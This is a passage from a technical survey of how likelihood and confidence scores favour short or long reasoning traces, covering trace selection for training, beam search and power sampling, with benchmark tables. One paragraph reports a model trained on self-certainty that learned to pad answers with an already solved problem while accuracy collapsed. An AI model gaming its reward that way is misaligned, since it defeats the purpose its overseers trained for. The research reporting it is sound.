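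The explanation is that the traces came from different models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote longer steps than the other three, and its traces had much higher averages. Its lowest point on the plot was above the highest point for any other model. Selection therefore favored its traces heavily, and if they were also shorter overall, the selected set would be shorter too. An invented example with two models shows how this works:

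| Written by | Tokens | Tokens per step | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8,000 | 60 | −0.40 |
| Model X | 10,000 | 60 | −0.38 |
| Model Y | 14,000 | 30 | −0.50 |
| Model Y | 18,000 | 30 | −0.47 |

For each model, the longer trace has the higher average log-likelihood. But the two traces with the highest averages both come from Model X, so the selected traces average 9,000 tokens and the rejected ones 16,000. When all the candidates come from one model, as in best-of-N, differences between models no longer affect the ranking, and selection can favor longer traces.

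Wang and colleagues argue that total length hardly matters compared with step length. When they regressed average log-likelihood on a, b, K / T and total length, the estimated effect of total length was close to zero. This is weak evidence, because a, b and K / T determine the average exactly, as the formula above shows. The estimated effect would be close to zero even if longer traces had higher averages because their b was higher.

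### Two corrections and their gains

The first correction, ASLEC-DROP, leaves out the first token of every step and averages the log-likelihoods of the rest. Only b remains in the formula, so P, Q and R all score −0.3.

The second, ASLEC-CASL, keeps the opening tokens but subtracts the estimated effect of their share:

corrected score = S / T − γ × (K / T)

A regression across the traces estimates γ at −0.68 for the full set. If openings make up 10% of one trace's tokens and 5% of another's, the correction raises the first trace's score by 0.034 more than the second's. In the worked example, γ would be exactly a − b, or −4.7, which again gives all three traces a score of −0.3.

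Wang and colleagues tested the corrections by training four small models on 4,000 traces selected by each method. The table shows the models' average scores on four mathematics tests. For the two AIME tests, the average includes both single-attempt and best-of-four scores.

| Model trained | Average log-likelihood | ASLEC-DROP | ASLEC-CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.4 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
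| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.4 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8 | 40.6 | 45.4 |

Across this dataset and a larger one, the corrections beat the strongest earlier method, which averages within steps, by 6.3 and 9.1 points on average.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.4% after training on the traces with the highest average log-likelihood, well below the 73.2% it scored after training on a random selection. Training on the traces with the highest ASLEC-CASL scores gave 80.0%, but training on those with the lowest still gave 77.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from no longer concentrating on one kind of trace, and a smaller part from the corrected ranking itself. Because the uncorrected selection was concentrated on one source model, it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from long steps and how much from other features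 of that model's writing.

These results concern training data. Wang and colleagues did not test whether either correction helps pick the correct answer from several attempts at a question. PiCSAR-N, which also divides by length, does not adjust for step length.

### Late tokens, repetition and padding

Tokens also become easier to predict as a trace goes on. Wang and colleagues divided traces into 20 segments by position and found that average log-probability rose steadily from first to last. Late in a trace, the model has already defined its symbols and chosen a method, and much of what it writes refers back to earlier text. Suppose the first 5,000 tokens average −0.45 and the next 5,000 average −0.35. The trace's score then rises from −0.45 to −0.40 just because the trace continued.

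The rise in confidence can reflect real progress. *ERR+* (2026) tracked entropy through reasoning traces and found that it fell more sharply in correct ones. Correcting for the whole effect of position could therefore discard information about whether the model had found a solution.

But repetition can produce the same rise. If a trace of 1,000 tokens averages −0.40 and the model then repeats all of it at −0.02 per token, the average rises to −0.21. This helps explain why perplexity favored some of the responses that never reached an answer.

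Padding of this kind can also raise self-certainty, as some of its inventors found in later work. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to increase the self-certainty of its answers, as measured by a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 training steps, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the score was computed by the model being trained, so that the scoring changed during training.

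Rewarding confidence can also shorten responses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training on several certainty scores reduced responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while repetition rose. Neither result measures the bias in ordinary best-of-N, because training changes the model as well as the choice among its outputs. But they show that a score with little connection to length in ordinary samples can still reward changes in length once a model learns to maximize it.

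### Confidence over local windows

A high average can hide a confused passage in the middle of a long trace. To avoid this, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. It computes token confidence from the most likely tokens at each position. A trace's score can be its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf discards low-scoring traces and takes a confidence-weighted vote among the rest.

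With 512 traces per question, keeping the 10% with the most confident endings raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, from 69.6% under majority vote to 83.9%. It raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. Keeping 90% of the traces instead usually changed accuracy little. With 128 traces per question, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that similar confidence scores barely changed the vote, except when filtering to 10% left few votes.

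Confident padding at the end of a trace can raise an average, but it cannot raise the lowest-window score if an earlier window was bad. However, the lowest-window score brings back a preference for short traces. Once a trace is longer than one window, each new token creates another window, so the minimum, like S, can only fall or stay the same.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* measured this effect with 16 traces per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Within a problem, the lowest-window score correlated with length at −0.53 on MATH-500 and −0.75 on GSM8K. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong traces was 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, compared with 0.715 and 0.636 for preferring the shorter trace. When the part of the score explained by length was removed, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, about the same as guessing.

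Confidence drifts slowly up and down over thousands of tokens, so a longer trace has more chances to include a low stretch. As a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest-window confidence fell by 0.74 on average. When the researchers shuffled the token confidences within each trace, lowest-window confidence fell by only 0.15, because shuffling spreads high and low values evenly and gives every window nearly the same average.

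Scoring only the last 2,048 tokens avoids taking a minimum over more windows for longer traces. It can still favor a trace that ends in repetition, and it measures confidence where tokens are usually easiest to predict. For traces shorter than 2,048 tokens, the ending score and the lowest-window score both equal the average over the whole trace. In the small-model study, 44% of the answered MATH-500 traces and 75% of the answered GSM8K traces were this short.

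The small-model results may not apply to the larger models and harder problems on which DeepConf did best. Fu and colleagues compared their filters with majority vote but not with a filter that keeps the shortest 10% of traces, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from selecting shorter traces.

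## Beam search over reasoning steps

Best-of-N compares finished traces, but beam search also discards unfinished ones, so a poor score can eliminate the right trace long before it reaches an answer. In translation, wider beams produced shorter and worse output. Some recent experiments on reasoning problems also found lower accuracy with wider beams, but short traces do not seem to be the cause.

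### Beams of whole steps

In translation, a beam search extended its candidates one token at a time. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, extended them by a whole reasoning step, which is about a paragraph. With a beam width of k, the search works as follows:

1. Sample k possible next steps for each of the k partial traces, which gives k² candidates.
2. Score every candidate.
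3. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores and repeat, for up to 24 steps.

A width of 4 therefore gives 16 candidates per selection. At a width of 1, the model writes one step after another and the score has no effect.

The researchers compared two scores for ranking candidates. The first was the average log-likelihood of all the text so far, including the question, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. The second was the probability that the latest step was correct, as estimated by a process reward model, a separate model trained to score single reasoning steps.

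### How the best of many scores becomes inflated

Suppose a score measures quality with some random error. A single candidate's error is as likely to be positive as negative, but the highest score among many candidates probably has a positive error. The top-scoring candidate therefore tends to look better than it is, and this overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

Dalal and colleagues make two assumptions to calculate the effect. Every score equals the candidate's true quality plus noise from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Exactly one of the n candidates is correct, and its quality exceeds that of all the others by a gap Δ. The best-scoring wrong candidate then gets an expected boost of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets none on average. Setting the boost equal to the gap gives the maximum useful pool:

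n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Since the pool contains k² candidates, the maximum useful beam width is the square root of n, rounded down.

| Gap-to-noise ratio, Δ / σ | Maximum useful pool | Maximum useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the score greatly raises the limit on beam width, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the score before widening the beam.

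They describe the limit as conservative because real pools often contain several correct candidates and a beam keeps more than one. It is also conservative because it marks the point where the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one, and search can still be useful beyond that point. With a ratio of 1 and one correct candidate among 16, the correct one has the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with a 6% chance of picking it at random.

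The assumption that only one candidate is correct also matters a great deal. If half of all sampled steps are correct and the ratio is still 1, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is correct about 86% of the time, and a larger pool raises that figure. With equal normal noise and a positive gap, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. Inflation alone therefore can't make one round of selection worse than picking at random. If wider search lowers accuracy, the score probably ranks wrong steps above correct ones on some questions.

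### Results on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
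| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |
| Qwen | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |

Perplexity clearly did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the results at different widths are independent, the two declines are only 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors. All three models gained from the process reward model, each by about two standard errors.

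The results fit the formula but do not test it, because Dalal and colleagues could not observe the gap or the noise directly and inferred the maximum useful widths from the accuracy figures. The two scores also differ in more than noise, since one covers the whole text and the other covers only the latest step. Nobody knows at what width the gains from the process reward model would stop, because the experiments ended at width 4. At that width, one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single processor.

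Other work suggests that such gains do stop. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) used trained models to guide the search. With few samples, guided search was more likely than repeated independent sampling to produce at least one correct solution. With many samples, it fell behind because it had pruned valid paths. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), by contrast, a language model scored partial answers from 0 to 100, and larger search budgets improved the results in every setting. The largest budget was 20 continuations per step with five kept, so the two findings may cover different ranges of search budget.

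Pruning can go wrong even when the scores contain no noise. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a task with H-token outputs in which beam search, using an exact score for partial outputs, rejects every candidate with the right first token. This happens at any beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), or about 524,000 for a 40-token output.

### Why perplexity need not favor short traces here

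Perplexity is already an average over tokens, so the search's failure need not come from a preference for short traces. If length did affect the ranking, it probably favored longer steps. The opening tokens of each step are hard to predict, and unfinished candidates at the same depth have the same number of steps, so these tokens make up a smaller share of a candidate with longer steps.

Including the question in the average can strengthen this effect. Suppose the question has 200 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −2.0, and two candidate first steps, of 50 and 100 tokens, both average −0.3. The shorter candidate scores −1.66 and the longer one −1.43, because the longer step dilutes the question's low average more. Dalal and colleagues do not report the lengths of the traces, so it is unclear how often this determined which candidate was selected.

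They did examine individual selections by Mistral on high-school biology, where accuracy was 63.0% at beam width 1 and 59.7% at beam width 4. For one question, a path to the wrong answer scored −3.0405, slightly higher than the −3.0496 for a path to the right answer. Adding two tokens to the 50-token step in the example above would change its score by more than this difference of 0.0091.

In 44% of 2,770 selections, the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in average log-likelihood per token, which Dalal and colleagues interpret as nearly random selection. But averaging makes differences look small. Over 300 tokens, a difference of 0.1 in the average corresponds to a difference of 30 in the sum.

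They also looked at 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong traces consistently scored higher than the correct ones. This is weak evidence that the score is biased toward wrong answers, because a wider search usually finds higher-scoring traces, whether they are right or wrong. A fairer check would also include questions that the model answered correctly only at width 4.

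*From r to Q\** (2024) reports a summarization experiment using a 6-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. Beam search with two beams produced better and shorter summaries than with one, but more than two produced worse and much longer ones.

### Wider beams in reasoning models

In the broadest test on reasoning models, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) report that accuracy falls or stays flat as the beam widens. They call the decline inverse scaling. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of 2 for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and more gradually for DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, accuracy leveled off or declined.

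The detailed results compare a beam of 8 with a majority vote over 8 independent samples. The AIME columns combine 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per trace across all tests, calculated from the totals where both are available.

| Model | AIME, beam | AIME, vote | GPQA, beam | GPQA, vote | Tokens, beam | Tokens, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
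| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 68.3 | 81.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 13,400 | 13,300 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 58.3 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.7 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 12,400 | 11,200 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 25.0 | 38.3 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 6,300 | 4,000 |

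Majority vote was more accurate for every model on AIME. This shows that voting makes better use of eight traces, but it doesn't show that a beam of 8 is worse than a single sample.

*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reported single-sample results for two of these models. A beam of 4 beat a single sample in five of seven comparisons. For QwQ-32B it did so on all three AIME sets, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop beyond width 2. On the second AIME set from 2025, QwQ-32B scored 69.2% with a single sample and 78.6% with a beam of 4. In the later paper it scored 60.0% with a beam of 8. But that set has only 15 problems, so each problem is worth almost seven points.

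The later paper describes its beam only as a set of "high probability partial hypotheses". A diagram in *First Finish Search* shows beam search ranking both unfinished and finished candidates by the model's own probability, so the score was likelihood and no process reward model was used. The score was probably the summed log-likelihood, although neither paper says whether the software divided the sum by length, as some beam search software does.

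Even if the search used the sum, there is little sign that short traces caused the decline. Beam search traces were at least as long as ordinary samples for four of the five models with both figures. Candidates in a beam share much of their text, so their lengths stay similar. In the one contrary result, from the earlier paper, QwQ-32B's traces were 14% shorter with a beam of 4 than with single samples, but they were also more accurate on AIME.

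The relation between length and accuracy is further evidence against brevity as the cause of beam search's lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long traces on problems for which a model had produced both. On easier problems, DeepSeek-R1's short traces were right 95% of the time and its long traces 72%. On harder problems, the figures were 61% and 48%. A preference for short traces should therefore have helped DeepSeek-R1, yet it was one of the models whose accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen3-32B did better with long traces on hard problems, 45% compared with 22%, but beam search gave it slightly longer traces than sampling did.

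The token limit may explain the largest gap in the table between beam search and majority vote, which scored 30.0% and 65.0% respectively on AIME. Qwen3-235B-Instruct could write at most 5,000 tokens, and its traces averaged more than 4,000 even with the less demanding GPQA questions included. Many AIME traces probably reached the limit before giving an answer. A majority vote can still succeed if a few of the eight samples finish, but beam search scores nothing on a question if the trace it returns is unfinished.

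### A filtered beam that scales well in theory

Beam search has a potential advantage over best-of-N on long problems. If a model has an 80% chance of writing the right token at each of 40 positions, a complete sample is right about once in 7,500 attempts. Best-of-N needs a single sample to get every token right, while beam search can build the sequence piece by piece. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a modified beam search, the number of samples needed to keep the right output grows only polynomially with the output's length. Comparable guarantees for best-of-N require a number of samples that can grow exponentially.

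The beam search ranks partial outputs by summed log-likelihood, and a separate reward model chooses among the finished ones. Every output in the theory has the same length, so length cannot bias the ranking. The theory also assumes that the software can't read the model's probabilities, so it samples N next tokens after each partial output and estimates each token's probability from how often it appears.

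This method can greatly overestimate the probability of rare tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 2% at each of the first two steps, and the remaining probability at the first step is spread over very many wrong tokens. With 150 draws, a wrong token that appears once gets an estimated probability of 0.67%, far above its true value. If that token has two continuations with a probability of 50% each, both resulting paths score about 0.33%. The right path has a true probability of only 0.04%, so the overestimated paths crowd it out of the beam. As in the argument by Dalal and colleagues, the search favors candidates whose scores happen to be too high.

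He et al. prove that plain beam search can lose the right output at a wide range of beam widths. If the right token has probability 1/C at each step, there are cases where the search loses the right output at least half the time unless N exceeds C²/16.

Their modified version, confidence-filtered beam search, discards tokens with low estimated probabilities before ranking the candidates. Cohen and Beck used a similar remedy in translation, barring tokens far less probable than the best one available. The ideal threshold is slightly below the right token's true probability, but that probability is unknown in practice, so the practical version discards tokens that appear less than 30% as often as the most common one. With the ideal threshold, the number of draws needed at each step grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C², if the output length and the other conditions are fixed.

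The guarantee depends on a strong condition called prefix competitiveness. At every length, the right output's prefix must be more probable than any other prefix of that length, by at least a fixed average margin per token. If this holds and the exact probabilities are available, greedy decoding finds the right output without a beam. The theory is therefore mainly about how much sampling it takes to estimate the probabilities. A weaker version of the condition lets a few wrong prefixes be more probable, provided the beam is wide enough to hold them and the right one.

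Without such a condition, more samples may not help. He et al. construct a case where beam search with a width of 1 loses the right output at least three times in four, no matter how many tokens it draws. Real reasoning problems may often violate the condition, since Zenn and Geiping found that more probable responses to the same prompt were usually no more likely to be correct.

The guarantee requires at least 11,000 draws per step when C is 50, while the proof that plain beam search can fail covers only up to 156. That proof also needs a vocabulary much larger than six million tokens, which no ordinary language model has.

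He and colleagues tested both versions with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices. They drew 12 tokens after each partial output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The filter settings are fractions of the most common token's frequency.

| Beam width | No filter | Filter at 15% | Filter at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
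| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 48.0 |

Widening the plain beam from 2 to 8 raised accuracy by 16.4 points, far more than filtering did at any width. At width 2, the best filter added 1.6 points, or eight problems, which could be chance. At width 8, the 30% filter lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, presumably because it discarded useful continuations.

Matrix multiplication suits beam search because it follows a fixed procedure and the right next token is often the most probable one. Different attempts should also produce traces of similar length. A wider beam also gave the reward model more finished answers to choose from, so likelihood was not responsible for the whole gain.

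## Power sampling: drawing traces by a power of their likelihood

Power sampling draws complete traces at random but favors probable ones more than ordinary sampling does, whereas best-of-N and beam search keep the highest-scoring candidates. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling as a way to get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without training the model. The method uses the summed log-likelihood S with no correction for length, so it should strongly favor short traces, but in the paper's tests the traces did not get shorter.

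### Sharpening whole traces instead of single tokens

If p(y) is the model's probability for a complete trace y, the power distribution gives that trace the probability

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all possible traces. An exponent α of 1 gives ordinary sampling. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the mode.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α gives different results from power sampling, although the two look similar. Temperature raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales them to sum to 1 at each token. The power distribution is rescaled only once, over complete traces.

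Suppose a model starts with token *a* 40% of the time, followed by only one possible continuation, and with token *b* 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. Each trace starting with *b* then has probability 0.2. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights *a* by 0.4² and *b* by 0.6², so it chooses *a* 31% of the time. The power distribution weights *a* by 0.4² and *b* by three times 0.2², so it chooses *a* 57% of the time. Karan and Du consider this useful for reasoning because it steers the model away from likely tokens that lead only to uncertain continuations. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that for any exponent above 1 there are models for which the two methods almost never produce the same output, even when outputs have only two tokens.

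### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute Z for a real model because it covers every possible trace. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two traces' probabilities. With their settings, α = 4 and blocks of 192 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Write the next block at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the trace so far.
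3. Keep the text before that position and rewrite the rest, up to the end of the current block, at the same temperature.
4. Replace the old version with the new one with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(new)⁴ / q(new)] ÷ [p(old)⁴ / q(old)], and q is the probability of writing the rewritten part at low temperature.
5. After ten attempts, move on to the next block. Stop at an end-of-sequence token or at 3,072 tokens.

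For a trace of 679 tokens, power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The reinforcement-trained version learned from other problems in the same collection.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 600 |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 69.0 | – |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 679 |
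| Reinforcement-trained model | 78.5 | 671 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained.

Later samplers aim at the same distribution but run faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 traces in parallel and periodically replaces those with low weights by copies of those with high weights. It takes at most about three times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Karan and Du's method. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) samples possible continuations to correct the low-temperature probability of each next token. Zhou and colleagues keep Karan and Du's algorithm but regenerate traces from positions where the model's uncertainty has just risen sharply, because these positions often determine the trace's approach. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to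 imitate the power distribution, which removes the need for a search.

### What 100 extra tokens cost

Suppose two traces are equally probable except that one has 100 additional tokens with an average log-likelihood of −0.3. The longer trace's total log-likelihood is then lower by 30, so ordinary sampling draws it e³⁰ times less often than the shorter one. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 draws it e¹²⁰ times less often, which is a further factor of e⁹⁰, or about 10³⁹.

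This compares only two traces, and there are many more possible long traces than short ones. The toy model whose most probable output is empty includes both effects. Its average output length falls from nine words under ordinary sampling to 6.6 at a temperature of 1/4. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the output is empty 99.93% of the time.

Temperature has a much weaker effect on length because it rescales at every token. At step t, the rescaling divides by Z_t, the sum of the next-token probabilities after raising each to the power α. To turn low-temperature samples into power samples, a sampler must undo these divisions by giving each trace the weight

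W = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

No Z_t exceeds 1, so W never rises as the trace grows. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, Z_t is 0.656 at α = 4, and 100 such steps multiply W by about e⁻⁴². A step at which the model is certain leaves W unchanged. In Azizi and colleagues' method, a trace's weight stops changing when the trace ends, while longer traces continue to lose weight. The ratio R in Karan and Du's sampler also simplifies to the product of Z_t for the new version divided by the product for the old version.

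*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives evidence that length bias matters in practice. It used reinforcement learning to train models toward a sharpened distribution and found that training was unstable when response length could vary. The paper attributes the instability to the fact that no token can add a positive log-probability. When response length was fixed and the end token had no special role in the scoring, training became stable and the models improved on the base model.

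Azizi and colleagues also observed that strong sharpening from the first token tends to make Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, finish its reasoning too soon. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model scored 46.8% with ordinary sampling, 45.7% with Karan and Du's sampler and 40.8% at low temperature. It scored 50.6% with Azizi and colleagues' sampler, which raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. These scores measure accuracy rather than reasoning length, so they are only indirect evidence that early sharpening cuts reasoning short.

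### Why the sampled traces were not shorter

Karan and Du's traces were 13% longer than ordinary samples and about as long as the reinforcement-trained model's. There are several possible explanations, and all of them could be true at once.

Power-sampled traces consist of very predictable tokens. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an average log-likelihood of about −0.033 per token for power samples from the same model and benchmark. At that value, 100 extra tokens lower a trace's relative probability by a further factor of e¹⁰ instead of e⁹⁰. A 679-token trace has a total log-likelihood of about −22, the same as a 600-token trace averaging −0.037 per token, so a small gain in predictability can offset the additional length. Consistent with this, Zenn and Geiping found that their best-of-N outputs were shorter than the power samples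 but typically had a lower total probability. Still, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so predictable tokens reduce the pressure toward short traces without removing it.

The sampler may also stop well before it reaches the power distribution. Zhou and colleagues argue that random cuts usually fall too late in a trace to change its approach, and they prove that this can slow convergence in a simplified model of reasoning. Their sampler, which has the same target and also makes ten attempts per block, produced traces with higher summed log-likelihood on MATH500, so at least one of the two samplers was still some distance from the target.

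Very short traces are especially hard for Karan and Du's sampler to find because it draws its proposals at low temperature. Suppose that midway through a solution the end token has a probability of 1% and the leading token 90%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model would end there about once in 66 million attempts. Yet the power distribution gives the trace that stops there about e⁴⁷ times the weight of one that continues for 500 tokens with a log-probability of −0.033 each. Beam search in translation missed empty outputs in a similar way. Missing short traces may have kept the sampler's average length up, but this is conjecture.

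Sampling in blocks could also weaken the length penalty. During the third block, a candidate that ended at 500 tokens is compared with unfinished candidates of 576 tokens, even if those would eventually reach 1,000. The difference in length is then 76 tokens instead of 500. But a trace that ends early may be selected before longer ones can finish, so the net effect of the blocks on length is unknown.

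The definition of the power distribution is a weaker explanation. Karan and Du define it over sequences of a given length, and Zhou and colleagues define a separate distribution for each length. If every trace had the same number of scored tokens, length could not affect the choice. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) instead defines the model's distribution over sequences of any length that finish with an end token. Real traces end at different points, and if the software adds nothing to the score after the end token, the shorter trace keeps its advantage however the distribution is defined.

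The evidence best supports two explanations, predictable tokens and incomplete sampling. A researcher could distinguish them by running the sampler for many more steps and checking whether traces become shorter. The comparison should include low-temperature sampling, because it generates the sampler's proposals, which may already be longer than ordinary samples.

### More correct traces, worse majority votes

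A method that makes each trace more likely to be correct would seem to be a good source of traces for a majority vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it can make the vote worse. An invented example with α = 4 shows how:

| Answer | Traces | Ordinary probability | Power probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 traces at 10% each | 40% | 44% |
| Wrong answer W | 1 trace at 15% | 15% | 56% |
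| Other wrong answers, all different | 45 traces at 1% each | 45% | under 0.1% |

The correct answer gains probability, but the wrong answer W gains far more and wins the vote. Yang and colleagues call this coverage mismatch. A vote depends on the total probability of all the traces that reach an answer, whereas the exponent shifts probability toward individual traces with high likelihood. In one setting they examined closely, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, while its lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2.

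They tested three models on programming, mathematics and physics problems. For each problem they drew eight ordinary traces and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each trace by p(y)³. The exponent is 3 because ordinary sampling already supplies one factor of p(y). For programming, where correct outputs rarely match exactly, they chose the response with the most support from similar ones.

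| Benchmark | Model | Single trace | Plain vote | Power-weighted | Rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
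| LiveAoPSBench | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting lowered the score in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. It still beat a single trace in seven settings, so likelihood carried some useful information, but usually less than the vote did. In the other two, Nemotron-4B on mathematics and physics, it did worse than a single trace, so the most probable traces there were apparently less accurate than average. Short, incomplete attempts could explain this, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

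The experiment is more informative about best-of-N than about power sampling. With weights of p(y)³, a trace whose S is 0.65 higher than every other's outweighs the other seven combined, so the power-weighted vote usually returns the answer of the trace with the highest S. Eight fresh draws from the power distribution could give different results, because they could include traces that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

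Yang and colleagues checked their weighting against repeated power sampling on 1,118 other questions, and the two methods agreed on 99.55% of them. But there they weighted traces that a power sampler had already produced, while in the main experiment they weighted ordinary samples.

### How variation in length drives the shift

The second cause that Yang and colleagues identify is dose mismatch: the same exponent changes the distribution a little on some questions and drastically on others. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the sharpened one. For exponents close to 1,

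divergence ≈ ((α − 1)² / 2) × Var(S)

where Var(S) is the variance of the summed log-likelihood across traces for one question.

The formula does not mention length, but S is the length T times the average log-likelihood per token, m. If T and m vary independently and neither varies too widely, then

Var(S) ≈ (mean of m)² × Var(T) + (mean of T)² × Var(m)

The first term is the contribution of length. Suppose the traces for a question average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and m averages −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Length contributes 3,600 to the variance and predictability contributes 324, so length accounts for more than 90% of the total. If longer traces have higher values of m, as they often do, the two contributions partly cancel and the variance is smaller.

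With a variance of about 3,900, even an exponent of 1.01 would give a divergence of about 0.2. At an exponent of 4 the approximation no longer holds, but the sums are so spread out that nearly all the weight in a small sample would fall on one trace.

Harder questions can make the problem worse because their traces are longer. If typical length and its standard deviation both grow tenfold while the distribution of m stays the same, Var(S) grows a hundredfold. A fixed exponent would then sharpen most on the questions with the longest traces, whether or not likelihood is a better guide there.

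### Ranks instead of likelihoods

Yang and colleagues' repair ignores the size of the differences in S and uses only the order. Each trace gets a rank u, the share of traces for the same question whose S is no higher than its own. Its weight before rescaling is e^g, where

g = 1 − (1 − min(u / 0.75, 1))²

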